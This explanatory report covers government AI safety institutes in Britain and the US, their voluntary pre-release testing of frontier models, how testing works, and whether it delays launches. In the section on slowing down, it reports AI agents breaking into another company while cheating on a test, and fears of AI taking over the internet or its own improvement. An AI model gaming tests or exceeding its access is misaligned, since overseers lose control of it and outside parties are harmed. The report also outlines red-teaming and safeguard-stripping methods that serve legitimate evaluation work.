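# Can government AI safety institutes help companies with safety without slowing frontier AI? The arguments and the evidence

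## What the institutes do, and what it would mean for them to slow AI

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI models, usually without any power to approve or forbid them. Britain and the United States each announced one in early November 2023. A year later, *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, then the director and chief technology officer of the British institute, counted ten such bodies around the world. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build these models and let the British and American institutes test many of them before public release. The institutes report their findings to the companies, which decide how to respond.

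People disagree about whether the institutes' work slows AI down. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use "slow" to mean different things and are confused about who is doing the slowing.

### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023 the companies did most of the testing of the most advanced models themselves, and nobody outside could check the results. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives this as a reason for building a public body, along with the lack of any common standard for companies' safety research. It also argues that only a government can properly test for national security dangers, because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. For example, a tester needs to know how chemical weapons are made to judge whether a chatbot's advice on the subject would work.

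Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the British institute on 2 November 2023, the last day of an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the aim was to stop developers "marking their own homework". The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team the government had assembled a few months earlier. Ian Hogarth, who chaired both, recalled in the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the science department employed one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023.

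On the same day, world leaders and the main AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models. Under the terms set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), developers remain responsible for devising and running safety tests, while governments ensure that outside tests also take place before and after release. The statement does not require companies to wait for test results before releasing a model.

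The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the American institute during the summit, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The department placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards.

Neither body can stop a release. The UK government wrote at the start that its institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions. The reasons were partly economic. According to Hogarth's 2024 report, one tenet of the government's AI strategy was that premature or overly broad regulation can damage innovation. Ilott and Leung mentioned a government plan to give the institute a basis in statute, but it still had no direct regulatory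 powers in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That article, which is about the American institute under its later name, also reported that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the American body. The American body also has no permanent legal existence. A June 2026 draft bill from the House Science Committee Republicans would establish it by law, which would make it harder to abolish but would not give it a veto over anything.

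### What a testing agreement contains

The institutes can't require companies to give them access to models, so they depend on companies' consent. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised before the Bletchley summit to give the British institute access to their latest models ahead of release. By May 2024 the institute had tested at least one frontier model before its launch, and by November it had evaluated 16 models, some of them already public.

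The American agreements came later, with OpenAI and Anthropic signing the first in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the institute's access to major new models before and after release. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that these were memoranda of understanding with no legal force. The British and American institutes had agreed in April to work together on testing, so they planned to give the two companies feedback jointly.

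On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed as well. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then renegotiated their own deals, so every major American frontier developer was taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations. That total seems to cover tests both before and after release, and it includes models that were still unreleased, so it is not the number of models launched after a government test.

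A company gives the institute early access to a model, often including a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model for harm, such as trained refusals, filters on questions and answers, and monitoring of accounts. They interfere with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, for example in hacking or biology. If a model refuses to discuss a virus, the tester learns nothing about how much it knows, even though someone who gets around the refusal will have access to that knowledge.

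*UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the British institute asks companies for two versions of a model: the one they plan to release, and a "helpful-only" one that has not been trained to refuse requests. Testing the helpful-only version shows how dangerous the model could be if its safeguards failed. Testers red-team the release version, meaning they attack it on the company's behalf to find weaknesses, to learn how well the safeguards work. The institute also wants to be able to train the model further, since a determined attacker might do the same. The American agreements of 2026 add testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other parts of government.

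The last element is a channel for reporting back. If the testers find a way past a filter, they tell the company, which can then patch it. In September 2025 the American institute announced in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that both companies had made specific security improvements after working with it and its British counterpart. For anyone who hopes the institutes can make models safer without delaying them, this channel is the most important part of the arrangement, because it gives the company something useful in return for its effort.

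### The changes of name

Both institutes have dropped the word "safety" from their names. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a sharper focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and none on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, which was mostly right, though its list of risks at the launch in 2023 had included bias. The usual short name, UK AISI, fits both the old name and the new one.

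The US gave a more combative explanation for its change. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But the tasks he gave CAISI included voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, the part of the old institute's work that affected companies most directly.

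On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", on the grounds that the new term better captures what the technology can do (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By 12 October CAISI had taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly the same as in 2025, with "SI" replacing "AI", and the agreements they include are still voluntary. CAISI is the more useful name to know, because the body has done most of its work under it.

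### Four meanings of "slower"

Someone who says that testing slows AI might mean any of these:

1. A later public release. The company offers the model to everyone on a later date than it otherwise would have. The difference between the two dates is the release delay.
2. A narrower first release. The model comes out, but only to a small group of chosen customers, in what companies call a limited preview.
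3. Slower training or research. The work of building the next model takes longer.
4. Diverted staff time. Engineers answer testers' questions when they could have been doing something else.

One of these effects can happen without the others. A company can keep a finished model from the public for a month without losing research time, because its own staff can keep using the model. It can still start a limited preview on schedule. A test can also take up a lot of engineers' time without delaying the launch.

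Slower research matters most both to people who want a slowdown and to people who fear one. It is also the kind of slowdown that pre-release testing is least able to cause, because the tests come when a model is finished or nearly finished. Testing could affect research indirectly, for example if the company lost revenue it needed for computing, or if a result were bad enough to send the model back for more training. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for a deliberate slowdown of frontier progress, as The Indian Express' *Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI to be ‘SpaceXSI’* noted, but a week of government red-teaming doesn't provide one.

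Testing with an institute takes company staff time, though the amount is hard to estimate because companies don't normally publish the hours. UK AISI wants regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the people at the company who have the most experience evaluating the model. There can't be many of them, and their colleagues presumably want their help too in the weeks before a launch.

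### Who causes a delay

Three different actors can hold a model back: the institute, another part of government, or the company itself.

An institute has the least power to slow frontier AI. It can ask for more time, deliver its results late or report something alarming, but in each case someone else has to decide to wait.

Other parts of government can do much more. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI sits inside the Commerce Department, but Transformer reported that it was only peripherally involved in these episodes. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before it went offline, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and cabinet members were fighting over.

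Companies also delay releases voluntarily. In spring 2026, before any export controls, Anthropic declined to release Mythos to the public because the model was so good at finding security holes in software, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). No institute made the decision in either of the two delays involving the Mythos name.

Sometimes both the institute and the company contribute to a delay. Suppose UK AISI finds a way around a model's safeguards and the company delays release by a week to fix it. It seems fairest to call this the company's decision, made with the institute's information, and then ask whether and when the company would have found the flaw anyway. Cases involving pressure are harder to classify. A company might agree to a longer test because it worries about what the rest of the government would do if it refused. At some point, a voluntary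 arrangement of that kind becomes licensing, meaning that nobody may release a model without government permission, whether by law or only in practice.

In the United States, the line between the institute and the rest of government has also become less clear. CAISI has a role in the testing framework that followed an executive order of June 2026. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A month later, in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), former officials described an informal reporting line from CAISI to a White House office. If that arrangement lasts, it will be harder than it was in 2026 to tell whether the institute or the rest of government caused a delay.

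### The missing date

Even with the terms defined, release delay is hard to measure. It is the actual launch date minus the date on which the company would have launched without the test. The actual date is public, but the other is counterfactual, and companies rarely publish even their best guess at it.

Suppose a company gives an institute access to a model on the 1st of the month and launches it on the 8th. If the company's own final checks and server preparations would have run until the 8th anyway, the institute's test delayed nothing. If everything else was ready by the 3rd, the test delayed the launch by five days. An outsider sees the same two dates in both cases. To tell them apart, the outsider would need to know whether the test was on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the earliest possible launch date, and that is internal company information.

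Public records give only limited evidence of whether testing delays releases. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect published figures on how long outside testers had with each model, then spot-checked them. Many models had no figure, and the available figures often gave the date of access rather than the time spent testing. UK AISI received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, and the model launched on 29 September. Anthropic described this as fairly short notice, which hints that the testers had to fit their work to the company's launch date, but doesn't show whether Anthropic could have launched earlier.

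A leaked internal schedule wouldn't entirely settle the matter either, because a company that expects an institute to want a week will include that week in its plan from the start and then launch on time. Measuring the delay would require the schedule the company would have drawn up if the institute had never existed.

Government orders are much easier to detect than delays requested by the institutes. When officials take a model off the market, there is an announcement, or at least complaints from customers, and the dates are known. A launch that slips by four days because a tester asked for more time isn't visible outside the company. Any count of known delays will therefore overrepresent government orders, and it could miss small delays from the institutes even if they were common.

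## The arguments for and against

Whether a delay is worth accepting depends on what the testing achieves. Supporters of the institutes say that testing helps companies innovate, while free-market critics expect it to slow innovation down. Other critics think that a tester who can't stop a release is too weak to matter. Some people, including the heads of leading AI companies, want AI development to slow down. Another complaint, an old one, is that only big companies can afford government review.

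These views overlap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants both stronger testing and slower progress. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, distrusts most AI regulation but supports voluntary testing.

### Testing as a help to innovation

When OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements with the American institute in August 2024, its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said that "safety is essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation". Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told Jackson that the institute's expertise would help the company find and reduce risks before wide release. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, hoped the rest of the world would build on the arrangement.

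One argument behind such statements is that credible outside tests build trust, which gives customers a reason to buy AI. A hospital, for example, may put off buying a model if it can't tell whether the model will leak patient records. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment that President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, rests on similar reasoning. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, its controls and audits aim to give companies, customers and the public more confidence in advanced AI.

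But the accord calls for an independent outside auditor, who needn't work for a government, so the trust argument supports outside testing in general more than it supports the institutes. The British institute also offers limited reassurance, because it refuses to declare any system safe.

The argument from expertise is stronger, because governments hold secret knowledge about weapons and cyber-attacks that makes them hard for a private auditor to replace. In its 2025 statement on the renaming, the U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to develop tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, a group that neither a startup nor Google could assemble.

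An institute can also save companies money by designing a test once for all of them to use, which lets outsiders compare the results. Specialists need a long time to design a good test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and the design costs about the same whether one company uses it or five do. The saving is only partial, because the largest companies will also want their own tests.

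The companies' praise in 2024 is weak evidence for any of this. California's legislature had just passed SB 1047, a bill that would have penalised developers for violations, whereas the agreements with the institute carried no penalties. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was important for the testing to happen at the national level, which Jackson took as a dig at the bill. The praise shows that the companies preferred an agreement to a law, but it is little help in judging whether they expected the testing to benefit them. There is better evidence from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements even though the governor had vetoed the bill and they could have walked away.

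### The fear of a brake

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a case for "permissionless innovation", the idea that developers should be free to launch products without first getting approval. Four months later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

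Neither Vance's nor Lutnick's complaint fits voluntary testing very well. Vance was attacking regulation, and an agreement with no legal force isn't regulation. Lutnick promised both that security standards would stop limiting innovators and that CAISI would keep their products secure by national security standards, which Carvao (2025) called "somewhat contradictory". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the institute was continuing its core mission under a new name. The administration disliked talk of AI safety but kept the testing, so it presumably didn't think the testing slowed AI development much.

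The more serious worry is that testing might turn into licensing. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, used China as the warning. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added security assessments and registration for public chatbots and similar services. Regulators then began to withhold approval until a model's political output satisfied them, which turned the register into a licensing system.

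Loesel, writing while the White House was considering a review of models before release, expected the same forces to work in Washington, because officials who can hold up a finished model's revenue can demand concessions. One administration might ask for proof that the model won't help build a cyberweapon, and the next might ask why it disagrees with federal policy. Ball made a related point on an 80,000 Hours podcast, saying that "regulation invites path dependency". He thinks people are still far from understanding the long-term problems AI will cause, so rules written now could lock in a bad arrangement.

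Yet Loesel recommended that companies voluntarily keep sending models to CAISI a few weeks before release. He credited the idea to Ball and Kevin Frazier and presented it as the alternative to compulsory review. He opposes a system in which companies need permission to release a model, and CAISI has no power to grant or refuse it.

A voluntary scheme could still become compulsory, but China is a poor example because registration there was compulsory from the start. The American case is more relevant. When Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described him as "effectively creating a licensing regime". However, he used export law, so he would have had the same power even if CAISI had been closed.

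Critics are right that "voluntary" can mean very little when the department asking for a test can also take the model off the market. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) cites the administration's compact with universities as a precedent. The compact was formally voluntary but came with threats over federal grants and visas.

The other fear is losing time to China. According to Fortune (2026), many people have long believed that a pause in AI development would give China the advantage. That is a reasonable worry about a pause, but it applies poorly to pre-release testing. If testing delays every American model by a week, the public always gets models a week later than it otherwise would. The delays add up across models only if the company also has to stop work on its next model, and normally it doesn't.

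### Testing without teeth

Some critics have the opposite complaint. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who blogs as thezvi, thinks it would be insane for a leading company to release a model without testing it, and he now thinks the same about releasing one without outside tests. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he writes that this doesn't give the tests "any teeth", because nothing has to happen if the results are bad.

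He has a similar worry about the risk reports that companies publish, because a company that wants to game one probably can. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy a California law and keeping another for its real decisions.

In June 2026, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving very fast while political institutions could barely get started. He wanted mandatory testing for dangers like cyber-attacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He also wanted the government to be able to "in a narrow way, block deployment of unsafe technology", as he put it in Good Morning America's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026). The administration hasn't taken up either idea. When Trump signed the September accord, he called it morally binding and said that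 AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

A weak test could also be worse than no test if it gives a company credit it hasn't earned. Just Security argues that voluntary regulation lets the major companies "borrow the legitimacy of the state". When a company announces that the government tested its new model, many readers will assume the government approved it, even if the company hasn't claimed that.

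The best reply is that a tester with no power gets things that a regulator might not. Companies give the institutes models with the safeguards removed, and their engineers explain how the safeguards work. They would probably be less forthcoming if the person asking could block the launch, and their lawyers would want to join the calls. (A law could compel access, but it is harder to compel candour.)

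A tester can also influence a company without having a veto. If an institute reports a hole in a company's filter, the company has its own reasons to close it, such as avoiding angry customers, lawsuits and bad headlines. This works when the repair is cheap, but much less well when the only remedy is to hold the model back for months, because following the institute's advice could then lose the company a great deal of revenue. So the critics seem right about the worst cases, which are the ones they care about most, and too pessimistic about ordinary flaws.

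The problem of unearned credit has a simpler solution than a veto. The institute or the company can publish what the testers examined, how long they had and what they couldn't see. Readers would then notice when an announcement left out these details.

### The case for going slower

Some people think an institute is wrong to avoid slowing AI. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt work on frontier models to leave time for making them safe, as Semafor reported. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By August 1,376 had signed, at least a quarter of them anonymously.

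Deseret News (2026) summarised the petition as a request to slow development until humans can be sure of controlling the models. The passage it quotes is milder, warning that capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control AI and that society "may need the option to buy time".

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The other was that in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to cheat on a test. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

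He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend the time making models safe. He saw little sense in the pause others proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, the plan would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. It would not halt research. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully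 taking over its own improvement.

Altman quickly promised to accept embedded evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

Others were suspicious of the motives. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had accused AI companies of stoking fears about cybersecurity to sell the solution. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could 'Outrun Our Ability to Understand and Control'* quotes him as asking, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing for possible stock market listings, when attention is useful. But marketing is a poor explanation for why employees signed anonymously, or why two Anthropic researchers had given up their jobs over similar concerns, as ABC News reported.

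A more practical objection is that a company or country that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development. Amodei argues that coordination would let American companies slow down without losing their lead, provided that the United States keeps its export controls on China. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is even larger than Amodei does. Even if they are right about the lead, they might not persuade either government.

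Amodei worries that a new model can start helping to build its successor inside a company long before anyone sends it to an institute, so the evaluators he proposes would examine training as well as finished models. He named METR, a private organisation, as an example of a possible evaluator, though Fortune reported that the companies want government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown. An institute could perhaps take on that job, but it would need far more access than it has now, and probably a law.

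### Large companies and small ones

Vance also complained in Paris that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". He cited the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, saying that small firms face endless legal costs under it and that some have blocked European users.

The general argument is that fixed costs hurt small companies more than large ones. If a government test takes up five engineers for two weeks, a company with thousands of engineers will hardly notice, but a startup with ten loses half its team for that time. Waiting also hurts the startup more, because it may have only one product and a few months of cash, while the large company can keep selling its existing models. It is therefore natural to be suspicious when a large company asks for rules. Axios expected Amodei's June proposals to bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

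Open-source developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download the model and run it. Many of them earn little from it, so they have no obvious way to pay for a review. Yet testing before release is more valuable for their models, because they can't patch the copies that other people have downloaded. A company that runs a model on its own computers can improve a filter the week after launch.

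Leaving small developers alone is a good answer to much of this. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed that rules should apply to companies that spend above some level, for example on AI research or computing. They estimated that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

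SB 1047 had instead covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Critics pointed out that this would cover smaller and smaller developers as computing became cheaper, so legislators added a minimum cost of $100 million. The computing threshold would also almost certainly have missed o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A spending test avoids both problems reasonably well, though it could still miss a cheap model from an unknown firm.

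Voluntary testing already works roughly this way, since the main American agreements are with the largest developers. A small company that isn't asked to take a test spends nothing on it, but being left out might hurt the company. Under the executive order of June 2026, the government and developers choose "trusted partners" who get early access to some models. Just Security notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing them, and that the law firm A&O Shearman was soon urging companies to position themselves for selection. If customers come to expect a government test, a startup that the institute has no time to test could lose sales even without being regulated. This is a reason to publish the tests that don't involve secrets, so that anyone can run them.

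### When a test is worth waiting for

Much of the disagreement comes down to a few quantities. A test pays for a given launch when

(chance of a serious flaw) × (chance of finding and fixing it) × (harm avoided) > cost of waiting.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 5% chance of having a flaw that would cause $500 million of harm. If the flaw exists, testers have a 50% chance of finding it, and the company has an 80% chance of fixing what they find, so testing has a 40% chance of getting the flaw fixed. The test is then worth 0.05 × 0.4 × $500 million, or $10 million. If each day of waiting costs the company and its customers $1 million, a delay of up to ten days is worthwhile.

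The answer changes quickly with the assumptions. In each row below, one thing differs from the starting case:

| Assumption | Value of the test | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10 million | 10 days |
| The company would have fixed half of these flaws without the institute | $5 million | 5 days |
| The chance of a serious flaw is 1% | $2 million | 2 days |
| The company counts only the tenth of the harm that it would pay for itself | $1 million | 1 day |
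| Nobody can act on the result | $0 | 0 days |

The row about the company's own share of the harm matters most for a voluntary scheme. Most of the damage from a serious cyber-attack would fall on other people, so a company acting in its own interest would accept only one day of delay when ten would be worthwhile for society as a whole. This is the best argument for giving someone else the power to make the company wait. It holds only if they can estimate the harm better than the company can and have no other reason to hold the model back. Loesel's worry about political concessions concerns the second condition.

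This calculation is much less useful for catastrophes. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw that would cause $50 billion of harm, with the same 40% chance of finding and fixing it. The test is worth $20 million and justifies a delay of 20 days. If the chance of the flaw is one in 10,000, the test justifies a delay of only two days. No one can estimate such small chances well enough to tell these cases apart, so people with the same test results can reasonably disagree about whether to wait.

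False alarms also cost money. If one test in ten delays a launch by five days over a flaw that turns out to be harmless, the average cost at these prices is half a million dollars per test.

"Support without slowing" describes the case where a test runs alongside the company's other preparations and doesn't delay the launch. Almost any competent test is then worth running, because it only has to be worth more than the staff time. A test that delays nothing can still be useless, however. Supporters also don't need to promise that there will be no delay, because a test can be well worth having even if it delays a launch by three days.

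A pre-launch test by a government institute is useless for that launch if its findings can't change the release, the safeguards or the fixes. If the institute reports a serious flaw the night before launch, and the company won't move the date, can't improve its filters and has no fix available, the company releases the same model it would have released without the test, and the test prevents no harm at launch. A late report can still be useful, since a company that runs the model on its own computers might repair the flaw a week later.

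The finding may also help people outside the company. If officials learn that a model is unusually good at breaking into a certain kind of software, they can warn banks and hospitals to update it. Loesel supports early access partly because it lets the government identify threats and coordinate a response. Ball and Ramakrishnan go further and suggest that the main task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, may be to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. To help in this way, testers don't need influence over the launch, but they need to reach the people who run the banks and hospitals in time.

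## How long testing takes, and when it delays a launch

An institute can test a model without delaying its launch only if the testers get access early enough to finish before the company is otherwise ready. They often have little time. According to the dates miclchen collected, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days in November 2025 and had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 the following February. CAISI had about a week with each. A thorough test takes several weeks, so the testers must start earlier, the company must wait, or the testers must leave something out.

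### The steps of a test

Testers do much of the work before they see the model. UK AISI designs its experiments and drafts its report in advance so that staff can start testing as soon as they get access, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). This preparation can take months without delaying a launch. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AI models try to break into, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on it took four days, from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI released the model in mid-November.

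Once the company grants access, the testers connect the model to their own secure systems. Both sides have secrets to protect, because the company has an unreleased product and the testers know how people might misuse the model. UK AISI gives each pre-release test a code name and limits access to a list of named staff.

Automated tests need the least human effort, so they come first. In some, the model answers questions, and another AI model grades the answers using experts' marking schemes. In others, the model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a multi-step task, such as finding a string of text hidden in a computer system.

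The first scores are often too low. A model might fail because its instructions were unclear or because it lacked a tool, and a determined criminal would eventually fix both problems. So the testers spend time on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. They rewrite the prompts, add tools, train the model further and try to break its safeguards. They then score it on different tasks from the ones they practised on, to avoid overestimating its ability. Elicitation is hard to finish in advance, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit the next.

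Expert red-teaming is slower. Specialists might work through a fixed scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. This takes so much of their time that they cover fewer areas and usually try each scenario only once. UK AISI also runs human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with AI and with existing tools such as internet search. It considers these studies too slow to run in every area.

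The testers then check their results and send the company a report. The checks don't catch everything. Diario TI noted that UK AISI's review of Zero Energy missed a router error that gave the models a better starting position than intended. Finally, the company has to respond. It might patch a filter in a few days, but retraining the model would probably take longer, and the testers may want to attack the repaired version too.

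### UK AISI's three tiers

In October 2024 UK AISI was piloting a system with three tiers of testing, which reserved the slowest work for the models that seemed to need it:

| Tier | Main work | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days for the tests, one to two weeks from end to end |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on the model, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
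| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes human uplift studies | Several weeks |

Only the light tier's end-to-end figure explicitly includes quality checks and reporting, so the other two might take longer in practice.

In tiered testing, a worrying or surprising result in one tier leads to more thorough tests in the next. This saves a lot of time when a new model is barely more capable than the last one. But if the light tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody runs the more thorough tests that might have found it. UK AISI said it didn't know how far results from one tier could substitute for results from a higher one.

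The institute called the tiers a work in progress, and it doesn't seem to have announced a replacement, judging by the titles of the posts listed on UK AISI's blog up to 26 October 2026. Its methods have changed a good deal since 2024, so the durations are only a rough guide. Going by them, three working days with Opus 4.6 would have been about enough to run the automated tests, but hardly enough to also check and report the results.

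### The delay rule

A simple rule gives the length of a delay:

delay = the larger of zero and (access date + testing time + fixing time − planned launch date)

The planned launch date assumes no test, and the testing time runs until the company has the results it wants to see before launching.

Suppose a company gives an institute access to a model on 1 March and plans to launch it on 22 March. The institute runs a 10-day light test and then a 10-day standard test, which ends on 21 March and leaves one day to spare. If the company then needs three days to fix a hole the testers found in a filter, the launch is two days late.

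Now suppose the standard test finds something so worrying that the institute wants to run a 21-day elevated test. That would end on 11 April, and the company has three options:

- Wait for the results and launch 20 days late.
- Start a limited preview on 22 March and open the model to everyone later.
- Release the model to everyone on 22 March while the testing continues.

A limited preview is a good option when the main danger is that strangers will misuse the model, because the company can choose customers it trusts. OpenAI began with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). If testing continues after a full release, the public is exposed to any flaws testers haven't found yet.

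A staged release can also help with open-source models, because testers can work on the model before the company publishes its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model's hacking ability. They reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it was well below that of the best models. They could work that quickly partly because they tested only cyber capabilities and called the result preliminary.

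Under the delay rule, giving testers the model a week earlier saves as much time as finishing the tests a week sooner. With access 41 days before launch, all three tests in the example would finish by launch. With 30 days, the longest window in the US executive order of June 2026, they would delay the launch by 11 days. So when testing delays a launch, the cause may be that the company handed over the model late.

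Adding up the durations can also exaggerate the delay, because some of the work can overlap. Biologists can question a model while it is attempting a hacking test, and a company can start fixing a filter as soon as testers report the first flaw. But the tiers have to run in order, because each tier's results determine whether the next is needed.

### Why tests take longer in 2026

The most capable models can work on a task for a very long time, so testers have to let them. Testers normally limit how many tokens, the short pieces of words that models read and write, a model may use on each task. If the limit is too low, the model runs out of tokens before it has shown what it can do.

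In July 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that the best models, when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, could succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimated task length rose to about 14 hours. Around 8% of the tasks in the institute's set of short hacking challenges needed at least 10 million tokens. The number of tokens needed grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one and billions for a week's work.

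Larger limits don't help everywhere. On a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. The gains seem largest in areas such as programming and hacking, where a model can check whether its work succeeded and try again.

These larger budgets can use up much of a short testing window. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, and the older GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median costs were only $168 and $429, so time limits testing more than money does here. A tester with a three-day window who finds a mistake at the end of a 42-hour run doesn't have time to repeat it. Running many attempts at once helps a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts would have taken about a week one after another, so several must have overlapped for the testing to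 finish in four days.

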